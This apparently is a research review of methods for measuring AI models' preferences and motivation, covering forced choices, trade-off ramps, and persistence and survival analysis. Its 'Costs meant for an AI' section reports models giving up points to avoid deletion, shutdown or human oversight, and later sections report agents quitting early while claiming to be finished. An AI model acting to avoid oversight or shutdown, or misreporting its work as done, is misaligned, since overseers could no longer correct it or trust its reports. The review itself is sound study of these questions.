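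The researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln(N) + b, to the utility of saving N lives in each country, then compared the numbers of lives that had equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Because the curve is logarithmic, a small difference in utility can produce a large ratio. If a is 1 for both countries, a difference of about 2.3 between their values of b gives a ratio of ten, because ln 10 is about 2.3.

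Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that this ranking came from the lack of a neutral answer. They asked GPT-4o to compare the same countries on a four-point scale, which forces a preference, and on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The four-point scale produced a ranking, but on the five-point scale GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair.

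The experiment shows that the ten-to-one ratio poorly predicts what GPT-4o will do whenever it can treat the countries equally. It can't rule out the possibility that GPT-4o has learned to say that all lives are equal and that the forced choice reveals a hidden bias.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models' preferences stay coherent when outcomes are made better or worse. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, so that each outcome became a seven-step ladder. The models chose between each step and the same 30 comparison statements. If a model's preferences are coherent, an outcome's win rate against a given statement should never fall as the outcome improves. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the ladders' win-rate curves met this condition. Yet the models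 could usually tell which steps were better, picking the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly.

Larger models were not reliably more coherent. With reasoning turned off, the pass rates for GPT-5.4 Nano, Mini and the full model were 25%, 54% and 41%. With reasoning on, they rose to 58%, 74% and 59%.

The test is strict, since one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. Curves that never fall still fitted the win rates closely, with an average R² of 0.93, so the trend was usually upward even where the win rate fell at single steps. If an intervention makes a task only slightly more attractive, its win rate against one alternative may therefore fall, so experimenters should average over many.

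A third objection is that a model's preferences may not fit a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and the potential victims of a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Such inconsistencies were larger than random variation around a single ranking could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed.

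Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several consistent rankings. If a third of its answers follow the ranking A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking. The same pattern appeared in questions of fact, so it need not mean that the model has competing values. For example, some of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers placed Denver third by population among 50 American cities, while the main one placed it 41st.

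These results are compatible with the high accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues found. Most randomly chosen pairs of outcomes are probably far apart in utility, so a rough ranking predicts the choice between them well. An intervention is more likely to reorder options that were close in utility, where a single ranking is least reliable.

### Choosing an outcome and choosing a task

When GPT-4o chooses between described states of the world, such as receiving a parrot, the choice has no consequences. Mazeika and colleagues themselves classify most of their data as stated preferences. Other experimenters ask the model to choose a task and then do it.

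In one of Wang and colleagues' prompts, the model sees two versions of the same chore, one with twice as many items. It names its choice on the first line and then has to complete that version. The options differ mainly in the amount of work, so a model that keeps picking the shorter list, whether it comes first or second, is avoiding work or tedium. *Social Priors* uses the same format with 30 creative and 30 tedious tasks, and also varies whether the work benefits a user, a third party or nobody. It measures preference from the probabilities the model gives to the letters "A" and "B" rather than by counting repeated answers, so asking once in each order gives a graded preference.

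The experimenter doesn't have to let the model finish the task it chooses. Language models write their answers from start to finish, so work that comes after a choice cannot affect it, and Nahum and colleagues could stop their models after the choice without changing the result. The prompt does have to announce the work, and the choice has to respond to that announcement. *Social Priors* describes tedium as the largest known preference in this research, which suggests that choices often do respond to announced work.

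A model may also pick the task it does best, so these comparisons, too, should use tasks it does well both before and after the intervention.

A related comparison sets general principles against concrete cases. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and then posed specific scenarios. Their measure of deviation is

D = |P(principle in the scenarios) − P(principle in the general question)|

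A model that endorses a principle in nine of ten wordings but follows it in half of the scenarios has a deviation of 0.4. The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 agreed that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chose to swerve a car into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people to save the same five.

Some of the deviations are less meaningful because a model can answer the general question and the matching scenario differently without contradicting itself. For example, one general question is whether *people* put attractiveness before money when choosing a partner, while the matching scenario casts the model as Peter and asks which of two women he likes. Lydia Nottingham, who has worked on the same problem, also objects to casting the model as a human character. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was excluded from the comparison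 because it gave neutral answers to 84% of the general questions, even though the prompts asked for one of two options.

### When the model may decline to choose

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested the effect of allowing neutral answers. For each of 24 models, they compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. The stated ranking came from abstract questions about which of two values should take priority, with every pair presented in both orders. The revealed ranking came from 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions. Each action had labels for the values that support it, and choosing it counted as a win for those values and a loss for the other action's values. The researchers converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

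In the forced version of each test, the model had to choose one of two options. The expanded version also let it answer that the two were equal or that it depends. Mahajan and colleagues excluded these neutral answers from the rankings. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

| Neutral answers allowed | Match between the rankings (ρ) | Correlation of the match with capability, 16 models |
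|---|---|---|
| In neither test | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
| In the abstract questions only | Higher for most models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| In both tests | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

Only the middle correlation with capability was statistically significant, so the response options even affect whether more capable models appear to act more consistently on their values.

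The models often chose the neutral answers. In the abstract questions, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100%. In the dilemmas, the Llama models mostly still chose a side, while versions of Mistral 3 8B were neutral nearly every time.

The rise from 0.2 to 0.7 makes sense if many of the forced answers were close to arbitrary. Suppose a model clearly prefers truthfulness to creativity but has no preference between creativity and adaptability. If it has to choose between the last two, the wording or position of the options may determine its answer, which still counts as a win for one of them. Enough of these arbitrary wins will distort the ranking. When the model can answer that the two are equal, those wins disappear and the ranking reflects its firmer preferences.

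Neutral answers in the dilemmas have the opposite effect, lowering the correlation, because they leave too little data. If a model is neutral in 95% of the 3,000 dilemmas, only 150 decisions remain to rank 16 values, and at 99% there are 30. A ranking based on so few decisions would correlate poorly with almost any other ranking. The low figures therefore don't show that models act against their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues call the correlation unreliable under these conditions.

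The match rose when neutral answers were left out, as the middle row of the table shows. This suggests that neutral answers tend to mark weak preferences or none at all, and are not just a trained habit of evasion. If models gave them regardless of how strong their preferences were, leaving them out should have shrunk the sample without raising the match. Forcing a choice in those comparisons can produce a preference that exists only because the question required one.

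Such a preference may still be consistent. A model that always leans towards privacy when forced to choose does favour privacy in the functional sense, but only under that condition. Forced choice is the relevant measure for an agent that has to take one of two jobs. If the agent can instead ask its user, split its time or decline, a forced choice may suggest a motivation that never affects what the agent does.

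Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its system prompt, told it to follow the ranking strictly, and gave it the dilemmas again with forced choices. A few models, such as Gemma 3 4B, then matched their stated rankings slightly better, but many, including the Claude models, matched them less well. The instruction may have failed partly because a model has to work out which values each action serves, and its answer may differ from the labels.

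Experimenters who allow neutral answers should count them. Suppose a model is offered 100 pairs, each with debugging and another task. Before training, it picks debugging in 12, the other task in 8 and neither in 80. After training, the counts are 48, 32 and 20. Debugging wins 60% of the decided pairs both times, so dropping the neutral answers would show no effect, while counting only the choices of debugging would show a fourfold increase. The full counts show that the model became far more willing to choose, but no more likely to favor debugging when it chose.

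## Trade-offs: what a model gives up to get or avoid something

If a model picks debugging over poetry in 100 of 100 choices, its preference may be strong, or slight but consistent. The count would stay at 100 even if training made the preference stronger. A trade-off test makes the model give something up to get debugging, and varies the amount to find where the model switches to poetry. That amount is meant to show how strong the preference is, in units of whatever the model gives up.

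### Calculating a switch point

Suppose the debugging task comes with dull forms to fill in and the poem does not. The experimenter offers the choice 50 times at each of six levels of form-filling and records how often the model switches to the poem. This procedure is called an intensity ramp.

| Forms attached to debugging | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share switching, before training | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
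| Share switching, after training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The Spearman–Kärber method, which comes from research on drug doses, turns each row into one number. Before training, the share rises by 0.2 between two and four forms, so the method places a fifth of the switches at the midpoint, 3. It places another 0.4 at 5 and the last 0.4 at 7:

0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.4

After training, the same sum is 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 9 = 7.4, so the model now accepts two more forms to get debugging. An ordinary forced choice would not have shown this change, because with no forms attached the model picks debugging every time in both rows.

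The calculation assumes that the share starts at 0, ends at 1 and never falls on the way. If the model still picks debugging half the time with ten forms attached, the ramp is too short. Many studies instead fit a logistic curve, with β₀ for its starting height and β₁ for its slope, and take the switch point to be −β₀/β₁, where the curve crosses one half. This always produces a number, sometimes one far outside the tested levels, so it is worth checking that a reported switch point lies within them.

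A switch point also depends on both sides of the trade. The rise from 5.4 to 7.4 could mean that the model now favours debugging more, or that it avoids forms less. Running the same ramp with the forms attached to a different task helps to show which. If the model also accepts two more forms to answer a gardening question, the training probably changed its response to forms.

### Points against pain

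The method was adapted from the animal experiments on hermit crabs and rats. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models in a one-move game. The model is told that its goal is to maximise points, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", rated in the prompt from 1 to 10. The researchers ran each pain level 50 times. In a control version that did not mention pain, every model picked 3 in all 50 runs.

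Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command R+ took the three points when the pain was low and mostly gave them up once it passed a critical level. Each extra point of pain multiplied the odds of picking 3 by 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.20 for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain at every level, so increasing the pain revealed no switch point for them, though their aversion appeared to be the strongest.

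In a second game, picking 2 brought pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points when the pleasure was great enough, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. A model's switch point for one kind of outcome is therefore weak evidence of its switch point for another.

The results were less consistent when pain levels were given in words instead of numbers. Command R+ went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating", the worst level on the scale. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8% with "excruciating" pain. Keeling and colleagues counted refusals as giving up points. That is reasonable for their purpose but would be a problem in an intervention study, because training that made a model refuse more often would lower its switch point even if the model weighed pain against points as before.

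Keeling and colleagues conclude that some models may represent in detail how strongly pain and pleasure motivate. As with the motivation ratings, a model could have learned this from text about people. The pain ratings also start at 1, and the control omits pain altogether, so when Gemini 1.5 Pro avoids pain rated 1 out of 10, it could be responding to slight pain or to the word "pain".

### Costs meant for an AI

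Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, closed that gap by adding a level of zero that kept the same wording. They also replaced pain with consequences that could apply to an AI system. In five versions, picking 3 led to reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, a period of shutdown, a period of human oversight or a chance that the model's weights would be deleted. In a sixth, picking 2 earned the model free time. They tested eight models with all six consequences, for 48 combinations, and ran each combination 50 times at every level from 0 to 10.

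The level had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of the 48 combinations, and in 15 of those 23 the switch point fell inside the range. The researchers then sorted all the combinations by the size and shape of the change.

| Classification | What the choices had to show | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | A large, smooth change in one direction | 1 (2.1%) |
| Threshold | At least a medium-sized change in one direction, which could be abrupt | 4 (8.3%) |
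| Weak | A significant change that failed the tests above | 17 (35.4%) |
| No trade-off | No significant change, or a very small one | 26 (54.2%) |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the top two rows, 10.4% of combinations, as coherent preferences, and conclude that current models lack a unified preference structure. Claude Opus 4.1 showed a clear threshold. It always took the points when the chance of deletion was zero and never took them when it was higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept taking them until the chance reached 50%.

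The 10.4% partly reflects a strict standard, because a single dip is enough to fail the test for a change in one direction, as with the ladders of Ajayi and colleagues. All 17 "weak" combinations had irregular curves, but in 11 of them the share of the model's main choice varied by more than 70 percentage points across the levels. Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to computing cuts, capability restrictions, oversight and shutdown all count as weak, even though each ranged from 0% to 100%.

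The 54.2% is also hard to interpret as an absence of preferences. A model that takes three points at every level is doing what the prompt asked. Its flat line would look the same whether it was indifferent to oversight or put the user's goal above everything else in the game. The researchers note that the Claude models strongly resisted giving up points.

GPT-4o's results have a different problem, which appears at the zero level. Its fitted curves imply that it picked 3 in only about 10% of runs when the shutdown lasted no time, and about as rarely when there was no free time to gain. The level had a statistically significant effect in both cases, but most of the avoidance was already present at zero, so GPT-4o seems to have responded mainly to the topic. Experimenters should check the results at zero before interpreting those at higher levels.

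The only adaptive result was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to capability restrictions, and the prompt for that category has a flaw. It describes the scale as running from "no shutdown time" to "the longest shutdown imaginable", which is the wording for a different consequence. Gemini's choices changed smoothly with the number, but it isn't clear which threat the number represented.

A model might also avoid deletion only because a deleted player cannot earn more points. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that it was the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points barely changed. GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, and its switch point fell from 7.34 to 3.82, although oversight never threatened its score. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the strategic explanation. But GPT-5's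 slope only changed from −0.20 to −0.16, and the final-round test used 10 runs per level instead of 50, so the smaller sample could explain why the result lost significance.

### Four rooms and a purse of coins

A one-move game reveals little about what a model would do if left alone. Tagliabue and Dung built a virtual environment with four rooms, each holding 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on topics the model had earlier said it would like to talk about, such as consciousness. The other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and harsh criticism of the model. After touring all four rooms, the model could enter a room, read and answer a letter, leave or wait.

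The experiment had 90 sessions, ten for each of three Claude models in each of three conditions. In the first condition, the model explored freely. In the second, after four letters, it received 200 coins and learned that entering a room now cost coins: 20 for its preferred topics, 10 each for coding and repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, the model instead earned coins for entering a room, 2 for its preferred topics and 20 for criticism. Both price lists pushed the model away from its preferred topics.

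| Share of letters read in the preferred room | Free exploration | Entry fees | Entry payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

With no prices, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 read most in the room that matched their stated interests, while Sonnet 3.7 spread its reading almost evenly. Payments led Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 to read more in the criticism room than in their preferred rooms (4.6 letters per session against 2.5 for Sonnet 4, and 5.8 against 2.3 for Sonnet 3.7). Opus 4 still read slightly more in its preferred room, by 3.6 letters to 3.3.

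Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference would normally reduce demand for the more expensive option to almost zero, so a share of about 25% still suggests a strong preference. This argument is unconvincing because the coins hardly worked like money.

The fee was for entry, so 20 coins opened a room with 20 letters. The coins had no other use, and the prompts gave no reason to save them. Of the 28 sessions with fees and a recorded final balance, only one ended at zero, and most ended with more than 120 of the 200 coins unspent. The totals also appear to include the four letters that each model read before any prices applied, which are a large share of the total in a session with about ten letters.

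The shares don't show how many letters each model read. Opus 4 read more letters in its preferred room when entry cost 20 coins (6.0 per session) than when it was free (4.6), because it read more letters overall. Confusion may partly explain Sonnet 4's fall from 55% to 28%, since it often got stuck in loops and did not work out that it could keep reading after paying once.

Payments had a clearer effect, even though the coins were just as useless. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, largely by going in and out of the criticism room without reading the letters. This shows that a number on a counter can strongly influence what a model does, a tendency that training on tasks with scores may have produced. It doesn't show that the model preferred criticism to philosophy, even with the payment, because the coins were for entering the room and not for reading.

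### Exchange rates from many choices

A ramp varies one cost at a time. Economists often vary several features at once and work out afterwards what each was worth. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* applies this to 240 choices between two hotel rooms, which differ in view, floor, minibar, cancellation terms and other features, and cost between 1,600 and 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. A logit model, which is much like the logistic curve above, estimates how much each feature adds to a room's utility. Willingness to pay is then

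−(utility of the feature) ÷ (utility of one extra dollar)

If a harbour view adds 0.6 and each extra dollar subtracts 0.002, the view offsets a price increase of 300 dollars in the model's choices.

The larger models gave interpretable values for willingness to pay, generally higher than those of a human comparison group. Several smaller models gave values that could not be interpreted. For some of these, a higher price made a room more attractive, so dividing by the price effect gives a meaningless result. Experimenters should therefore check the sign of the price effect before calculating willingness to pay.

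The money in these choices belongs to a user. The values the model gave went up when the prompt described a business traveller whose company was paying, and down when it described a student on a tight budget. They are best read as the model's estimates of what the user would pay. An intervention that changed these estimates might have changed only the model's assumptions about the user.

Researchers can also infer exchange rates from decisions under uncertainty. A model that raises an alarm once the chance of illness passes 20% treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, because the expected harms are equal at that threshold (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares ratios inferred from models' clinical decisions with those the models report. The reported ratios were often exaggerated, most clearly for missed cases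 versus false alarms. Adding an explicit probability to the prompt changed the inferred ratios substantially, so they depend on how the decision is presented.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's exchange rates depend on its task. Five models compared 50 outcomes, including lives saved, sums of money and changes to an AI system. They made the comparisons both when asked directly, with no task, and while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. Utilities have no natural zero, so the researchers set the utility of "no change" to 0 in every context.

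The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but the ratios changed much more. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest; this figure ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions in the school essay, but in none with the bare question.

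Comparing the largest of five estimates with the smallest exaggerates the typical difference, since random error alone would produce a gap. The average shift between two contexts was a factor of 1.55. Random error probably doesn't explain all of that shift. In a related test on Llama 3.3 70B's rankings of countries, changing the context made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

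Given Trhlik and colleagues' result, an intervention study should run the ramp in the same context before and after training. Training could raise a switch point by 20% and still change it less than asking for a school essay does. Repeating the ramp in two or three contexts would show whether the effect of training carries over to other contexts.

### Do the costs cost anything?

The obvious objection to much of this work is that the model faces no real consequences. Nobody inflicts pain on it, and its points disappear when the exchange ends. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not carry out their threats or grant the free time. On this view, the experiments record what a model writes when asked to imagine consequences.

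Much of the objection holds for the pain and deletion games. The model disobeys the instruction to maximise points in order to avoid something that is only described to it. The switch point therefore measures how bad a described consequence has to sound before the model departs from the user's stated goal. This behavioural tendency is real and useful to know about, but it may not predict what an agent would do if somebody were about to delete it. Some experimenters try to replace the description with an internal state, by steering the model along a direction associated with pain and recording which button it picks.

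However, a penalty doesn't have to feel bad to the model to be useful. In the functional sense of motivation, the model only has to avoid it when all else is equal. An experimenter can easily test this by offering two options that differ only in whether they carry the penalty. If the model picks between them at random, the penalty can't be used to measure the strength of its other motivations. Tagliabue and Dung could have tested whether their fees mattered to the models by offering two doors into the same room, one charging 20 coins and the other 2.

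Extra work is a sacrifice for a model if the model avoids that kind of work, or if a limited budget means that tokens used on one task are lost to another. Length alone isn't a sacrifice, because producing text doesn't tire a model. In Wang and colleagues' study, models had to do whichever task they picked, and they chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as putting lists in alphabetical order, than when it was creative. A thousand extra tokens of sorting is therefore a sacrifice, while a thousand extra tokens of fiction may not be.

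Success at an assigned task is probably the most dependable thing to ask a model to give up, because developers train models to achieve it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reverses this setup by making a hypothetical outcome, such as saving a number of animals, depend on how well the model does a real task, such as writing an essay.

In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, an agent could help another only by risking its own task. It had to run jobs on a shared computing queue with just enough capacity to finish them before a deadline. A second agent then arrived and could do nothing unless the first paused or cancelled some of its jobs. The queue was real software, and each place the first agent gave up made it less likely to finish on time.

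The models ranked differently depending on how much they had to give up to help. When a hostile reviewer insulted a subagent, Claude Opus 4.8 was the most likely of five models to comfort it, and Grok 4.3 almost never did. A kind message uses only a few tokens. In the queue, Grok was the most willing to give up places, and Claude was among the least willing. The two situations also differ in other ways, since an agent may treat a subagent it manages differently from a stranger. But when Cassel and colleagues examined Opus 4.8 separately, they found that it showed more regard for other agents when helping took less away from its own work. This is the pattern that trade-off tests are designed to detect. It doesn't show why the agent helped, and the researchers accept that it may have seen sharing as a means to some larger goal.

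The same approach would work for debugging. Suppose an agent has 40 turns to write a graded report, and can also fix an unrelated bug if it gives up some of those turns. The experimenter raises the deduction from 0 to 10 turns and finds the level at which the agent stops choosing to fix the bug, before and after training. The deduction should not depend on how long the fix takes, because otherwise training that made the agent faster at debugging would reduce the turns it gave up and look like stronger motivation. Repeating the test with an optional poem in place of the bug would show whether the agent had instead become less concerned with finishing the report.

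## Persistence and effort on tasks

In a persistence test, the experimenter gives the model a task that is hard, very long or secretly impossible, and records how much work it does before it stops. The model decides how much effort to put in, whereas in a trade-off test it accepts or rejects a sacrifice set by the experimenter. If a model made six attempts at a hard bug before training and twelve afterwards, it may have become keener to fix bugs, but it may also have learned to rerun failed commands or become slower to see that this bug can't be fixed.

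### What to count

The most direct measure of persistence and effort is the number of attempts, if each attempt is a distinct action, such as submitting a fix. A count of turns also includes other steps, such as reading files or waiting. Time taken depends partly on how fast the servers run. Users care about the quality reached, for instance the best score before stopping, but this depends on skill as well as effort.

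Tokens seem a natural unit of effort, and answer length correlated weakly with the motivation ratings that Nahum and colleagues collected. However, many developers let users set how much effort a model puts into reasoning. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that token use rises with this setting even on tasks the model solves at every level, so experimenters need to hold the setting fixed.

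Models can also use more tokens when they fail. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same visual puzzles. People spent longer on the attempts that succeeded, whereas models wrote more when they failed. The models' failed attempts also contained more hedging than successful ones of similar length. Training that made a model worse at debugging could therefore raise its token count.

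### A payment that never goes through

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, ran an exploratory experiment with an impossible task. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro access to a Bitcoin wallet and asked them to send 0.01 bitcoin to a recipient, such as the Humane League or the Chinese Communist Party. The sending tool always returned an error. To make the setting more realistic, two other tools, which listed addresses and showed the balance, failed half the time. The researchers counted how many times the model called the sending tool before giving up, with 50 runs for each recipient.

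In one run, Opus 4.8 tried to pay the Humane League and got a message about network congestion. It waited 30 seconds, tried again, waited 60 seconds and tried a third time. Then it stopped and asked the user how to proceed, so the run was scored as three attempts.

All three models made more attempts for some recipients than for others. Betley and colleagues also asked each model to rate, from 0 to 100, how much it liked the idea of a $10 donation to each recipient, and averaged 50 ratings. Across recipients, attempts correlated with stated liking at 0.62 for Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 16 recipients per model, the approximate 95% interval is about 0.2 to 0.85 for Opus 4.8 and about −0.1 to 0.76 for Gemini, so only the Opus result clearly excludes zero.

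Liking may also be a proxy for something else, such as how much the model thinks the payment matters to the user. In another experiment in the study, models chose leisure activities for a user who had asked for a random pick. Opus 4.8's choices followed its ratings of the user's welfare (a partial correlation of 0.35) more closely than its ratings of its own liking (0.14). Betley and colleagues did not separate liking from user welfare for the payments.

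The analysis excluded refusals so that the count would measure persistence rather than compliance. All three models refused to pay a "Hamas-linked Charity". GPT-5.5 also refused to pay the Democratic National Committee in all 50 runs, the Trump campaign in 47 and the Chinese Communist Party in 16. Its average for the Trump campaign therefore comes from only three runs, presumably the ones in which it was most willing. As with the questionnaires, an intervention that changed the refusal rate could shift this average even if persistence stayed the same, so experimenters should report the refusal rate alongside the number of attempts.

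When they could choose the recipient, Opus 4.8 and Gemini made more attempts than in any other condition, including those in which the researchers directly requested the same recipients. Betley and colleagues conclude that having a choice itself increases these models' persistence. Alternatively, the models may have persisted because they had just written down their reasons for choosing a charity. Researchers could test this by putting those reasons into a run with an assigned recipient. Choice made no such difference to GPT-5.5, for which this condition ranked ninth of 15.

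To limit costs, the researchers capped every run at 300 turns. The cap cut off 106 of Gemini's 850 runs and none of the other models'. When Gemini could choose the recipient, 68% of its runs were still going at the cap, after about 149 attempts each. The researchers counted only the attempts made before the cap, so the averages for Gemini's most persistent conditions are too low by an unknown amount. This could also distort the correlation between Gemini's persistence and liking.

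### Runs that hit the cap

Suppose five runs make 3, 5, 8, 149+ and 149+ attempts, where the plus sign marks a run that was still going at the cap. The mean is at least

(3 + 5 + 8 + 149 + 149) ÷ 5 = 62.8

but nobody knows how much higher it is. If the experimenter doubled the cap and the two long runs kept going to 299 attempts, the mean would rise to 122.8 without any change in the model. The median is 8 in either case. But the median would also be 8 if the two long runs had stopped at nine attempts, so it misses the most striking fact about this model. In Gemini's free-choice runs, the median isn't even known, because more than half of the runs hit the cap.

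A survival curve avoids both problems by showing the share of runs still trying after each attempt.

| Attempt | Runs that got this far | Runs that stopped here | Share still trying afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 60% |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 40% |
| 149 (cap) | 2 | unknown | unknown |

The curve stays at 40% from the eighth attempt until the cap. It separates two kinds of run that the mean combines. Raising the cap extends the curve without changing the earlier part.

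Some runs end early for outside reasons, such as a server crash. The Kaplan–Meier method handles these by multiplying, at each stopping point, the share of the remaining runs that continued:

S = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

where n is the number of runs that got that far and d is the number that stopped there. If a sixth run crashes after four attempts, it counts among the six runs at the third attempt but not among the four at the fifth. The share still trying after eight attempts is then 5/6 × 3/4 × 2/3, or about 42%. The method assumes that the crashed runs would otherwise have gone on like the rest. This assumption fails if, for instance, the most persistent runs also write the most and so exhaust the model's memory first.

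An experimenter can summarize each condition as a single number by taking the area under its curve up to a fixed point. For the five runs, the area up to 20 attempts is 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.4 = 11.2. This is the average number of attempts per run, counting only the first 20, and it is the same for any cap above 20.

Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, applied these methods to 19,200 runs of a marshmallow test. At each simulated minute, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite could eat the marshmallow for one point or keep waiting for two points at the end. It ate the marshmallow in 24.1% of runs, and about half of those times it did so at the first opportunity (12.5% of all runs). An average waiting time would not show this. The researchers report a median of about 14.8 minutes, but there is no overall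 median when 76% of the runs are still waiting at the end.

They also fitted a hazard model, which estimates how each condition changes the odds of stopping at the next step among runs that have not yet stopped. Requiring the AI model to question itself before acting multiplied the odds of eating by 1.42. Telling it to play a child rather than an adult multiplied them by 66, a result that probably reflects how well it can play a child.

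The reasons agents give for stopping need the same caution. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) extended the test to eight model families. "Child" agents mostly said they ate on impulse, while "senior" agents mostly said they had weighed costs and benefits. Among the agents that gave in near the end, about a fifth cited fatigue or boredom, as a person might.

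### Effort relative to ability

An agent that stops after two attempts may simply have run out of ideas. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing what a model achieves with what its measured skills would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its skills − random result)

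A model that uses its skills fully scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

In one task, the model gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can't see the blocks' heights, but it can measure each block as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. The researchers first recorded the model's errors on a separate task, estimating the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always uses the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The model's score is its gain in height over random towers, divided by the simulated builder's gain. If random towers average 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 16.8 cm and the model's towers 16.2 cm, the model scores 1.2 ÷ 1.8, or about 0.67.

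Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took too few measurements. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured every block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Longer contexts did not explain the decline. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it fell well short of what its skills allowed.

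The method suits intervention studies, although the models tested are old. If training makes a model better at measuring, both its actual result and its expected result with full effort rise, so the score increases only if the model uses more of its ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests an agent's ability first, then changes its environment to see whether its goal-directed behaviour persists.

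The weak point of this measure is that the skill test also takes effort. A model that makes little effort on both the skill test and the main task looks less able than it is, which makes its goal-directedness score too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones, which is plausible but hard to prove. Their scores agree fairly well with a simple persistence test, in which a tower collapses partway through and the model can either rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, models that rebuilt more also tended to score higher on goal-directedness.

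### Agents that stop early

Newer agents often stop with much of their allowance unused. In *SkillHorizon* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 11 of the 81 pages that one task required and stopped after 172 of its 1,715 permitted tool calls. When Gemini 3.8 Flash failed a task, it typically left 18% of its allowance unused in the shortest group of tasks and 96% in the longest.

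How often agents quit depends partly on how long the benchmark lets them run. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), 71% of incomplete runs ended because the agent declared itself finished with required work still open. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), which allows 90 minutes per task, 79% of unresolved runs were still working when time ran out. Some of those agents might have quit if they had been given another hour, so the two figures don't show that one set of models is more persistent.

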